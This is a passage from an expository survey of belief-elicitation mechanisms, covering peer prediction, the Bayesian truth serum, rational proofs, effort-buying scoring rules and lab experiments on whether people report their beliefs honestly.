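All these rules need an outcome to compare the report with. There is no such outcome when a shop asks customers whether they liked a camera, or when an examiner can't settle the question himself. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each person's report against someone else's.

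Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, give an example with numbers. Suppose that a product may be good or bad, and that everyone, including the shop, thinks it 70% likely to be good. A good product pleases each buyer with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The method then has three steps:

1. Each buyer says whether the product pleased her.
2. The shop works out what an honest buyer with that experience would expect of another buyer. By Bayes' theorem, a pleased buyer gives a 0.76 chance that the other is pleased, and a disappointed buyer gives 0.34.
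3. The shop scores this prediction against the other buyer's report, using a strictly proper rule.

If a disappointed buyer claims to be pleased, the shop enters a probability of 0.76 for her, although she believes it is 0.34. Under the quadratic rule, this lowers her average payment by about 0.18, as long as the other buyer is honest.

That last condition is a serious weakness. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, but everyone saying "pleased" whatever happened is also an equilibrium. In the example, an honest buyer earns 0.80 on average, whereas if all buyers say "pleased", each earns 0.94 for certain. Economists call this second equilibrium uninformative because the reports do not depend on what people know.

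The method also requires the shop to know what buyers believed beforehand. Asking each buyer directly for her prediction about the next buyer wouldn't remove this requirement. Witkowski and Parkes show that a prediction of 0.34 could come from a disappointed buyer in the example or from a pleased buyer who had thought the product only 6% likely to be good.

When people differ in how much they have computed, they can also be paid to agree with those who have computed less. Suppose the examiner asks a class about 8,051 and uses the same table, so that "composite" counts as a 76% prediction that a classmate will say "composite" and "prime" counts as 34%. A student who has found the factors may think that only one classmate in ten has found them and will say "composite". She'll earn more by saying "prime", because 34% is closer to what she expects.

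### Surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Dražen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum (2004) so that the questioner doesn't need to know what people believed beforehand. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. One part of her payment rewards an accurate prediction. The other part is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of people who gave her answer divided by the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. An answer therefore earns money when it is more common than people predicted.

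This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about others. A pleased buyer in the earlier example predicts that 76% will be pleased, while a disappointed one predicts 34%. So each expects the others, on average, to underestimate how many people share her experience.

| | "Pleased" earns | "Disappointed" earns |
|---|---|---|
| The product is good, and 80% are pleased | 0.21 | −0.37 |
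| The product is bad, and 10% are pleased | −1.30 | 0.41 |

These figures assume many honest buyers. A disappointed buyer thinks there is a 34% chance that the product is good, so she expects to earn 0.14 by telling the truth and to lose 0.79 by claiming to be pleased.

The respondents must still share the same background beliefs, and Prelec's original version needs many respondents, though Witkowski and Parkes developed another that works with three. Respondents can also still coordinate. If they all say "pleased" and predict that everyone will, no answer is more common than predicted, so everyone scores zero, which is less than they would earn by answering honestly. But if they all swap "pleased" and "disappointed" in both their answers and their predictions, they earn the same as honest respondents, because the formula doesn't depend on what the words mean.

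Without an outcome to check reports against, the questioner needs other information. Witkowski and Parkes drop the assumption of shared beliefs by asking each buyer twice, before and after she uses the product, how likely another buyer is to be pleased. If her estimate rises, she must have been pleased herself. The questioner must therefore reach buyers before they use the product. Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, consider a questioner who collects only the answers and knows little about people's beliefs. Such a questioner can't make honesty the best strategy for everyone. They show, however, that the number of dishonest reports need grow only with the logarithm of the number of people, so the dishonest share shrinks towards zero.

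*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasts against a better-informed forecaster's report instead of the outcome. Forecasters report one at a time and see all earlier reports, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecaster has seen the most, so the market uses her report to score the others. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each earlier one earns money for improving on the report before theirs. If everyone repeats the same number, the payments for improvement are zero. The method assumes that forecasters share background beliefs, that their private evidence is independent given the true answer, and that all of them reason perfectly and know that the others do.

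### Experts who care about the decision

So far, we have assumed that the answerer cares only about her payment. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts how likely an extreme weather event is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A climate scientist with ties to a construction company gains if the city builds more barriers, so she has a reason to overstate the risk.

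Suppose the city pays her $1,000 times her quadratic score and spends in proportion to the probability she reports. Her share of the extra business is worth $200 if she reports 1 and proportionally less for lower reports. If her credence is 0.3, she does best by reporting 0.4, which lowers her expected payment for accuracy by $10 but brings in $20 from the extra business. If the city paid ten times as much for accuracy, she would still do best by reporting 0.31. A small enough exaggeration always increases her expected income, because the expected loss grows with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit grows in proportion to it.

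Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision depends at all on what the experts believe. In the flood example, the unavoidable error in the city's spending grows at least in proportion to the outside incentives and to the square of how strongly spending responds to the reports. The error shrinks as the budget or the number of experts grows. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a scheme that concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to reports. For a family of decision rules, this scheme comes close to the best achievable result.

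Bribes are easier to counter than an expert's own interests. A construction company that wants to bribe the scientist must compensate her for the payment she loses by misreporting, so a large enough budget for rewarding accuracy makes the bribe cost the company more than it is worth. No budget removes the incentive to misreport for an expert who already owns shares in the company.

Savage noticed that a decision based on advice can also make the advice impossible to score. If an oil company doesn't drill where its geologist says there is no oil, it never finds out whether he was right.

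### What the rules assume about computation

The derivation of the quadratic rule assumes that an agent has a credence *p*. Savage doubted that people can easily find this number, even by questioning themselves. He wrote, "Vagueness is a major obstacle", and hoped that practice with scoring rules would help people overcome it. *The Measurement of Belief* reports that almost everyone who has thought about such methods feels uneasy about always asking for one more decimal place.

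A bounded agent may have credences that don't fit together, like the student who gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three claims about 8,051 of which exactly one is true. If the examiner scores each report with the quadratic rule, the student could lower all three by about 0.07 and earn 0.013 more in total, whichever claim is true. Reporting 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 maximizes her expected score on each claim, given her credence in that claim, but she can calculate that the lower reports would earn more in total. An agent with consistent credences never faces this conflict.

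Even an agent who knows *p* must either work out which report pays best or trust the questioner's word that an honest one does. Working it out is easy with the quadratic rule, but with peer prediction she has to estimate what other people saw, how they reason and whether they will be honest.

The student must also care about very small amounts of money. If the examiner pays $10 times the quadratic score and her credence is 0.49, she loses a tenth of a cent on average by rounding it to 0.5, and ten cents by saying 0.59. Choosing another rule won't help much, because Healy shows that no other rule with scores between 0 and 1 has a stronger minimum incentive across credences. The examiner could raise the stakes, but that brings back Savage's problem with risk, unless he pays in chances to win. Larger payments may also change the credence he is trying to measure, because they give the student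 more reason to finish the division before she answers. Even at $10, she expects about $7.50 for honestly reporting 0.49 and could earn the full amount by finishing the division first.

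## When does it pay an agent to work out the answer?

An examiner who pays by the quadratic rule leaves the student with a choice. She can report 0.49 now, or finish dividing and report 0 or 1. Let *k* be the amount by which the examiner multiplies her score, and *p* her credence. An honest report now earns *k*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)] on average. If she finishes the division, she earns *k* whichever way the answer comes out. Finishing is therefore worth the difference,

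*k* · *p*(1 − *p*),

and she should do it only if it costs her less than that.

When her credence is 0.49 and the payment *k* is $1, finishing the divisions is worth 25 cents to her. If the remaining divisions would take effort she values at 30 cents, she should stop and honestly report 0.49. If the examiner raises *k* above $1.20, she should keep going, and her honest report will be 0.

| Credence before finishing | Value of certainty when *k* = $1 | *k* needed to justify 30 cents of work |
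|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 25 cents | $1.20 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 9 cents | $3.33 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 cent | $30 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.1 cents | $300 |

An agent who is nearly sure gains very little from checking. An engineer who is 99.9% confident that a calculation contains no error gains a tenth of a cent per dollar by going through it again, however badly an error would harm the people who use the bridge. A student who has tried dividing 8,051 by every prime up to 79 has a credence of 0.96 that it is prime. At *k* = $1, certainty is worth less than 4 cents to her, so if one more division takes effort she values at 4 cents, she stops before trying 83, which is a factor.

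Most steps of a computation shift her credence without making her certain. Such a step is worth *k* times the variance, by her current estimate, of her credence after the step. For example, after four divisions she gives 11 a one-in-eleven chance of being a factor. Dividing by 11 would lower her credence to 0 if 11 is a factor and raise it to 0.54 if it isn't, so the division is worth 2.4 cents. But she can't always decide one step at a time. The first half of a long calculation may not shift her credence at all, in which case it is worth doing only if she plans to finish.

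### Payments designed to buy effort

The quadratic rule is an expensive way to get someone to work. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) considers a student who starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question and can investigate it at a cost. Suppose investigating costs her 30 cents in effort and always settles the question. The cheapest effective rule pays 60 cents for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 30 cents for "I don't know". Guessing earns her 30 cents on average, and investigating earns 60 cents minus the 30 cents of effort, so any increase in the 60-cent payment makes her investigate. The quadratic rule would need a payment of $1.20 to do the same. If investigating costs *c* and reveals the answer only with probability *r*, the minimum budget is 2*c*/*r*, compared with 4*c*/*r* under the quadratic rule.

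The cheaper rule is less useful to an examiner who wants to know credences, because it doesn't distinguish a student who is fairly confident from one who is certain. A student with a credence of 0.7 expects 42 cents from naming the likelier answer and only 30 cents from saying "I don't know", so she names the same answer as someone who is certain of it.

The examiner can save more by rewarding several tasks together. If he sets ten such questions and pays for each separately, he needs a budget of $6. If he offers a single prize of $3.01 for ten right answers, a student who works on all of them gains a cent after accounting for her effort, while one who guesses throughout has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning and gains about 0.3 cents on average. Hartline and colleagues study two simple families of rules. One pays the full budget if the student's performance passes a threshold and nothing otherwise,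 while the other adds up separate scores and caps the total. They prove that, for a given budget, the better of the two gets the student to do work worth at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule could achieve.

How much the examiner can save depends on what he knows. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal when the examiner knows how effort changes the agent's beliefs. They became interested in the problem because the quadratic rule had given students too little reason to grade their peers' work carefully. But Hartline and colleagues also cite Chen and Yu's result that the quadratic rule gives the best worst-case guarantee when the examiner knows only that the situation belongs to a certain large family.

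Effort can also be a matter of degree. Neyman describes work with Noarov and Weinberg on an expert who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. She can flip it as often as she likes today, at a fixed cost per flip. Suppose each flip costs 1 cent, she initially thinks every bias equally likely, and she chooses the number of flips in advance. With *k* = $10 under the quadratic rule, she should flip 11 times, and her typical error will be about 11 percentage points. With *k* = $1,000, she should flip 127 times, which only cuts the error to about a third of that, or nearly 4 points.

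Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg define an "incentivization index" for scoring rules, which measures the expert's expected error when she chooses the number of coin flips that maximizes her expected profit. They also find the proper scoring rule with the lowest index.

### Paying for an answer that nobody verifies

These schemes all need someone to learn the outcome eventually. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) describes a way to pay for answers to some very hard mathematical questions without finding out whether the answers are right.

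In the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)", each letter can be true or false, and five of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. To learn this number, the questioner asks the answerer for it, picks one of the eight assignments at random, and checks whether it makes the formula true. She then treats the claimed count divided by eight as the forecast probability that her assignment would make the formula true, and pays the answerer by Brier's rule. In Azar and Micali's version, the payment is twice the quadratic score, so it runs from $0 to $2.

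An answerer who says "five" is forecasting a 5/8 probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula, which is the true probability. Because Brier's rule is strictly proper, any other count earns less on average. For example, "five" earns $1.53 on average and "four" earns $1.50. The questioner pays $1.72 for "five" if her assignment satisfies the formula and $1.22 if it doesn't. She doesn't learn whether five is correct in either case, but she trusts the count because the answerer would have earned less on average by giving any other.

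The count is a fact of logic, so an answerer who knows it assigns any claim about it a probability of 0 or 1. Drawing an assignment at random creates an event whose probability is the unknown count divided by the number of assignments, and the questioner can immediately check whether that event occurred. With 100 letters instead of three, there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but she still has to check only one.

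#P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is quick to check. A computer can quickly rewrite any of these problems as a count of satisfying assignments, so the same payment works for the whole class. If the questioner only wants to know whether more than half of the assignments work, she can ask for "more" or "fewer" and then test a random assignment. She pays $1 for "more" if it works, or $1 for "fewer" if it doesn't. If 60% of assignments work, "more" earns 60 cents on average and "fewer" earns 40. Musatov and Potapov (2023) prove in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* that rational proofs with one very short message can settle exactly the questions that can be reduced to a majority question of this kind.

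An ordinary proof has to convince a questioner who assumes the answerer may be trying to deceive her. Azar and Micali show that, under standard assumptions, ordinary one-message proofs settle fewer questions than one-message rational proofs. With several exchanges, an answerer might give a wrong answer early to set up larger payments later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the payments from round to round. For example, if a wrong answer costs the answerer at least 10 cents when the largest payment in a round is $1, the questioner pays one-eleventh as much in each round as in the one before, so all the later rounds together can't make up for the loss. But if the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the problem, ordinary interactive proofs settle just as many questions as rational ones.

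All of this assumes that the answerer can do the counting and cares about even the smallest difference in payment. With 100 letters, a count that is wrong by one lowers the expected payment by about 10⁻⁶⁰ dollars. A bounded answerer could instead try 10,000 random assignments and report the share that worked, losing at most a two-hundredth of a cent on average. The questioner could have obtained such an estimate by sampling for herself. If the true share were 50.1%, the estimate would fall below one half about two times in five.

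### When wrong answers are faster

The reward gap is the smallest expected loss from a wrong answer. For a single question, the questioner can make up for a small gap by multiplying all the payments by the same factor. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) shows that this fails when the answerer can answer many questions carelessly instead of one carefully.

Their example is a threshold gate, a component that outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its *n* input bits are 1. The answerer announces how many bits are 1, and the questioner looks at one bit at random and pays by Brier's rule, again from $0 to $2. A count that is wrong by one lowers the expected payment by 2/*n*², which is $0.0002 for 100 bits. Suppose reading each bit costs the answerer a thousandth of a cent, so an honest count of 100 bits costs a tenth of a cent. The questioner would have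 to multiply the payments by five, offering up to $10, to guarantee that an answerer who is always wrong earns less than an honest one.

Now suppose there is a long queue of such questions. An answerer who reads all the bits of one input earns between $1.50 and $2 on average, depending on how many of them are 1. An answerer who reads nothing and gives a random number from 0 to 100 earns $1.33 on average. Two guesses earn $2.66, more than any single honest answer, and the answerer could make about 100 guesses in the time it takes to read 100 bits. Saying "50" every time is better still, because it pays $1.50 whatever the input. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because it also multiplies the income from guessing by ten.

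Campanelli and Gennaro call a rational proof sequentially composable if an answerer can't earn noticeably more by spreading the work of one honest answer over many questions than by giving that one answer. If every honest answer takes the same work and earns the same payment, a proof is sequentially composable when the fraction of the honest payment an answerer earns never noticeably exceeds the fraction of the honest work it does. The threshold example fails this condition because guessing earns at least 66% of the honest payment for about 1% of the work.

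The unique inner state assumption, which comes from earlier research on outsourced computing, connects payment with work. Under this assumption, an answerer who does a fraction of the work on a randomly chosen question gets the right answer with about that same probability, apart from a tiny allowance for lucky guesses. If this holds, the questioner can ask a batch of 20 questions, work out one herself and pay only if the answerer's result for that question matches hers. An answerer who solves half the batch is then paid about half the time, and the questioner does a twentieth of the work of solving the whole batch.

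The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because a guess is too likely to be right. It also fails if the examiner asks for the smallest prime factor of a random number near 8,051. Finding it can take 24 divisions, but the first division, by 2, gives the answer half the time because half the numbers are even.

Campanelli and Gennaro have the questioner check one random path through a computation instead of redoing all of it. Suppose she wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. The answerer states the total and the two half-totals. She checks that they add up, picks one of the halves at random, and asks for the two quarter-totals that make it up. After ten such rounds, she has done ten additions instead of 1,023 and has reached two of the original numbers, which she compares with the list. She pays the full amount if every check succeeds and nothing otherwise.

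If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, and the same applies at each level below. An answerer who has only added the numbers correctly in pairs has done half the work, and a false total will go undetected half the time. If the answerer has also combined the pairs into fours, both fractions rise to three-quarters, so expected payment increases in proportion to the work done.

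This fails if the answerer can compute during the questioning. It could work out one half-total correctly and make up the other to fit its false total. Half the time, the questioner would pick the correct one. If she picked the false one, the answerer could use the same trick on the quarter-totals. On average this takes two-thirds of the work of the full computation, and the questioner accepts the false total 99.8% of the time. Campanelli and Gennaro suggest preventing this by refusing to pay for delayed replies. Their proof covers only answerers who finish computing before the questions begin, and only computations with a regular structure, such as finding one coefficient of a fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for breaking a signal into frequencies.

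Limits on the answerer can also help the questioner. If the answerer can't break certain codes, the questioner can use cryptography to hold it to its earlier statements. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, uses this to build a payment scheme for any computation whose running time stays below a fixed power of the input's size. The questioner's work and the length of the messages grow only with the logarithm of the input's size.

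### Making a wrong answer cost more

A larger reward gap would remove the need for an answerer who cares about tiny sums. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) design payments for answerers who won't work for a fraction of a cent. One of their schemes applies to questions where evidence that is quick to check can support a "yes". Suppose the examiner asks a student whether 8,051 is composite. "No" earns her 50 cents, while "yes" earns her $1 if she names a factor other than 1 and 8,051, and nothing if she doesn't. A wrong answer earns her at least 50 cents less than the right one, however large the number is.

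Chen and colleagues extend this to questions that a computer could settle quickly if it had the answers to several such yes-or-no questions. These include many optimisation problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The questioner averages the payments for the separate answers, so the reward gap shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten questions, a wrong answer to one of them costs the agent about a tenth of what it would if that question were asked alone. Large gaps are hard to achieve when the questioner doesn't have time to read the whole input, because a single bit she hasn't read may change the answer.

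The 50-cent gap doesn't elicit the beliefs of someone who hasn't finished computing. After four divisions, the student's credence that 8,051 is composite is 0.51. Finding a factor would earn her an extra 50 cents if there is one, so the search is worth about 26 cents to her. If it costs 30 cents, she should say "no" and collect her 50 cents, although she thinks "yes" is slightly more likely. Even a student who was 99% sure that the number was composite would say "no" if finding a factor cost more than 50 cents. The examiner therefore learns whether the student has found a factor rather than what she believes.

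### When choosing how to think also has a price

Economists usually model a player in a game as choosing an action, but Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, model the player as choosing a computer program, and reduce the payoff according to the program's running time, memory or use of randomness. In one version of their prime-number game, a player who is asked whether a number is prime gets $2 for a right answer, gets $1 for passing, and loses $1,000 for a wrong answer. In standard game theory, the player should compute the answer however long the number is. But computing gains at most $1 over passing, so if computation reduces the payoff, the player should pass when the number is long enough. Guessing without computing is better than passing only if the player is more than 99.9% sure of the answer.

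Some standard theorems fail under these assumptions. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. Suppose players now receive a larger penalty for using a program that randomises than for using one that always makes the same move. Before penalties, some fixed move does at least as well on average as a random one against any opponent, so neither player will randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching. No equilibrium therefore exists in this game, although Halpern and Pass prove that one exists under conditions that include no extra penalty for randomising.

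Halpern and Pass show a more important result for elicitation, that the revelation principle can fail when computing lowers an agent's payoff. The principle is, roughly, that anything a set of rules can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by asking people for their private information and making it best for them to answer truthfully. Designers of payment schemes rely on it when they consider only truthful schemes.

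Imagine a buyer who can tell at a glance that a second-hand printer is worth more than $50 to her. If the shop offers it at $50, she buys it. A truthful scheme would ask for her exact valuation and sell her the printer if it exceeded $50. If thinking took no effort, the result would be the same. But if working out the figure takes more effort than the bargain is worth, she won't do it, and she'll have no valuation to report truthfully. A questioner who has to choose between two actions may likewise do better to ask whether a credence is above some threshold than to ask for the credence itself. Hartline and colleagues can still use the revelation principle because their model counts the student's effort in investigating a question but not in deciding what to report.

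The effort of thinking can also keep agents honest. Halpern and Pass point out that people may stick to a recommended strategy when it takes no effort to find and any alternative does. In the flood-barrier example, the climate scientist gained a net $10 by reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3. If she valued the effort of working out the most profitable exaggeration at more than $10, she would do better to follow the city's advice and report honestly.

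Halpern and Pass assume in their basic model that players know how much computation each program takes and can pick the best one without any further computation. The formula *k* · *p*(1 − *p*) needs a similar assumption, since a student can't judge whether finishing is worth the effort unless she knows roughly how long it will take. Pomerance misjudged this when he spent his first minutes looking for a shortcut. When there are many tasks, Hartline and colleagues note, working out which ones are worth the effort can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In their scheme, the instructor therefore announces the scoring rule along with a recommendation of which tasks to do.

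## Do people report what they believe when the task is hard?

The binarised rule rewards people with chances to win a prize, and a questioner can truthfully tell them that reporting honestly gives them the best chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people act on this. Misreports are normally hard to spot because the questioner can't see people's beliefs, so Danz and colleagues told people a probability and then asked them to report it.

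About 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%. The student then moved a slider to report how likely red was, for a chance to win $8. All the students heard that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but some learned much more than others about how the payment worked.

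| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the stated chance was 50% | When it was something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

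Another group learned their chances of winning only after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

The false reports missed by about 17 percentage points on average, so they were not just slips with the slider. Among students who saw all the figures, false reports tended towards 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of these students' reports were too close to 50% and 17.2% were too close to the nearer extreme. For students who saw no figures, these shares were 5.8% and 10.8%.

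The payment rule may explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% wins with probability 91% if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which costs the student 8 cents on average on an $8 prize. It can still look like an improvement, since the chance of winning rises 15 points if the urn is blue and falls only 5 if it is red. A report of 50% wins three times in four whichever urn the computer picked, and several students wrote afterwards that they chose it for this reason. One of them mentioned disliking risk, but the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

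Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the fully informed group's false reports at off-centre chances to the task itself, because students who saw no figures made that many too. They attribute another 25% to difficulty combining the two chances of winning, because the calculator removed about that many. They attribute the remaining 37% to something else about the payments, such as a wish to hedge. Hedging explains the results less well for the group that learned from feedback, because 27.5% of its off-centre reports were too extreme and only 8.7% were too close to 50%, although these figures cover only the last two rounds.

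In another experiment, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as under the binarised rule. People knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Nobody told them which pair gave the best overall chance of winning, and the payments alone did not lead most people to choose it. At 20%, half of them chose a pair with more even chances than the best one.

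Danz and colleagues propose two tests for any payment scheme, and the binarised rule fails both. The first is that telling people more about the payments should make them more honest. The second is that most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study using the binarised rule. When participants saw no payment figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did, and adjusting for confidence reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15. When participants saw the figures, the confidence gap was 4 points, which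 was not distinguishable from zero, and adjusting for confidence did not reduce the gap in entry.

### Manipulation or confusion?

Economists disagree about how far these results generalise. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had pairs of people discuss each question by text and agree on a number. They read the chats for signs that a pair believed one thing and reported another. They compared the binarised rule with a version of it that gave no payment figures, and with a price list, on which people choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with stated odds.

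People made few errors on easy questions. When 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, 97% of people answering alone under the binarised rule correctly reported 60%. In the chats under that rule, pairs' reports differed from a belief they had stated on only 8 of 671 questions. On harder questions, errors were common under all three payment methods. When the question required combining a starting probability with one draw from a jar, between 54% and 73% of pairs answered incorrectly, depending on the method. With two draws, at least 93% did so under each method.

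Some pairs used the payment figures as a hint when they had little idea of the answer. One pair discussed whether students at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia. They first thought of 90, but entered 100 after deciding from the screen that it offered a better chance of winning.

Chats show only the reasoning that people are willing to type to a partner. One pair, without exchanging a word, reported a 75% chance that a coin would land heads. Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, under which the most profitable report is always 0 or 100%. About 90% of people answering alone still reported 60% for the jar. So people may be honest under the binarised rule because they dislike lying or never look for a better report, rather than because the rule rewards honesty.

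Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh slider encouraged imprecise answers and that its changing figures distracted students. Imprecision alone can't explain the difference between the Pittsburgh groups, because students who saw no figures used the same slider. Distraction could explain it, but then the figures would still be causing the false reports. Healy and Kagel call their follow-up a "robust replication" rather than an exact one because they changed the participants, the display and the way people entered answers.

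In a near replication of an earlier study, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) confirmed that the binarised rule works better than the ordinary quadratic rule, though both could still work badly. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz and colleagues conclude that the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Burdea found in online experiments that the quality of reported beliefs may depend less on whether a method formally rewards honesty than on whether people understand the task and make an effort.

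The two sides give more similar practical advice than their dispute suggests. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy's online collection of methods, recommends a price list that is explained in the instructions but need not be shown when people answer. For a survey of methods, it cites Healy and Leo (2024), *Belief Elicitation*. Danz and colleagues also got better reports by leaving out the figures, but they are uneasy about an incentive that works best when people can't see it. They suggest asking simpler questions, such as which event is most likely or whether its probability is above 30%, so that the questioner can make a wrong answer cost more. Wilson argues in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation* that if forming an accurate belief takes effort, the payment needs to reward accuracy steeply.

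### When 50% means "I have not worked it out"

In the urn experiment, students could copy the probability from the screen. More often, people have to work a probability out, and they may doubt their calculation. The economists Enke and Graeber call this doubt cognitive uncertainty. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) describes a measure of it in which the researcher asks for a person's best guess of a quantity, then asks how likely that guess is to be within a fixed distance of the correct value. Someone who calculated carefully should give a higher likelihood than someone who made a rough guess.

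Enke and Graeber reported in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) that people who are less sure of their calculations give answers that vary less with the true probability. They overstate small probabilities and understate large ones, as if they were mixing their calculation with a default answer. We can write the report as

(1 − *α*) × *p* + *α* × *d*,

where *p* is the calculated probability, *d* is the default and *α* is the weight on the default. With two possible outcomes, the default is usually 50%. Enke and Graeber found that it moved towards 10% when they divided the possibilities into ten.

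Danz and colleagues fitted the same formula to their urn reports, with a default of 50%. They estimated *α* at 0.29 for stated chances of 20% and 80%, and at 0.15 for 30% and 70%. On average, a stated 80% became a report of about 71%, and a stated 70% became about 67%. Since these students had nothing to calculate, the estimates measure a pull towards 50% but not cognitive uncertainty.

A report can be honest even if it is compressed toward 50%. Suppose two urns are equally likely, the red urn holds four red balls and one blue ball, and the blue urn holds the reverse. If someone draws a red ball, the chance that it came from the red urn is 80%. A person who calculates 80% but sees only an even chance that her reasoning is correct, and who would have no idea which urn it was if her reasoning were wrong, should report 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. A payment rule that better rewards honesty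 won't move her report to 80%, because she needs to check her reasoning first.

A report of exactly 50% is therefore ambiguous. The person may have worked out that the outcomes are equally likely, worked out nothing, or wanted the guaranteed 75% chance of the prize. Danz and colleagues asked students to revise their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn. In cases where the evidence left the answer open, 11.6% of reports in the fully informed group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group that wasn't given payment figures, so many of the 50% reports in this experiment came from the payments. Enke and Graeber's follow-up question can help distinguish the first two explanations, because someone who reports 50% for a fair coin will be sure that 50% is right, while someone who hasn't done the calculation won't be.

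### Asking people about their own choices

Researchers have usually measured cognitive uncertainty without paying people for accurate answers. If they do pay, a person may change the choice she is asked about to earn more from her answer.

Suppose a student earns $1 for a right answer on a multiple-choice test. She thinks answers A and B are each 50% likely to be right and is certain that C is wrong. She also reports how likely her answer is to be right, and the examiner pays her $4 times the quadratic score of that report. If she chooses A and reports 50%, she expects 50 cents from the test and $3 from the report, or $3.50 in total. If she chooses C and reports 0%, she earns nothing from the test but is certain to get $4 from the report. She therefore expects to earn more by choosing an answer she knows is wrong, because the quadratic rule pays more on average when she is sure whether her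 answer is right.

A price list removes the conflict because her best answer on the test also gives her the best chance of winning the list's prize. If she believes her answer is right with probability *p* and reports honestly, that chance is (1 + *p*²)/2, which is 62.5% for answer A and 50% for answer C.

Pęski and Stewart show that such a remedy always exists if the question asks for the payoff the person expects from her choice, or for how far she expects it to fall short of the best possible payoff. They therefore suggest measuring cognitive uncertainty by this shortfall instead of by the probability that the choice is exactly right. The two measures are equivalent for a single multiple-choice question with a fixed prize. In many other problems they differ, and no payment can reward an honest answer about the probability of being right without sometimes distorting the choice.

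For some questions, such as how likely someone is to pass a test, no payment can reward an honest report without risking giving her a reason not to maximise her score. Suppose a student faces two questions, each with possible answers A and B, and thinks there is a 60% chance that both answers are A and a 40% chance that both are B. Answering A twice maximises her expected score, at 1.2 right answers, while answering A to one and B to the other guarantees exactly one. If the test pays $1 per right answer and the examiner uses the price list, with a $1 prize, to ask how likely she is to get at least one right, mixing her answers raises her expected earnings from the report by 32 cents and lowers those from the test by only 20 cents. Asking how much she expects her score to improve from one part of a test to another avoids this problem if the examiner designs the payment for that question.

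How many questions the examiner can safely ask depends on which actions are adjacent. Pęski and Stewart call two actions adjacent if, under some belief, those two and no others are optimal. When someone guesses a number and is penalised by the square of her error, only neighbouring guesses are adjacent, and the examiner can safely ask a wide range of questions. On a multiple-choice question, every pair of answers is adjacent, and each pair adds a restriction on what he can ask.

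A student with limited computation may never notice that she could gain from a wrong answer. But a questioner who has removed any such opportunity can truthfully tell her to treat each task separately, so she doesn't have to look for one. Pęski and Stewart also cite an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying players to report their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game. They suggest that the payments may have affected play more by changing how the players thought than by distorting their incentives.

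### Opinions formed when someone asks

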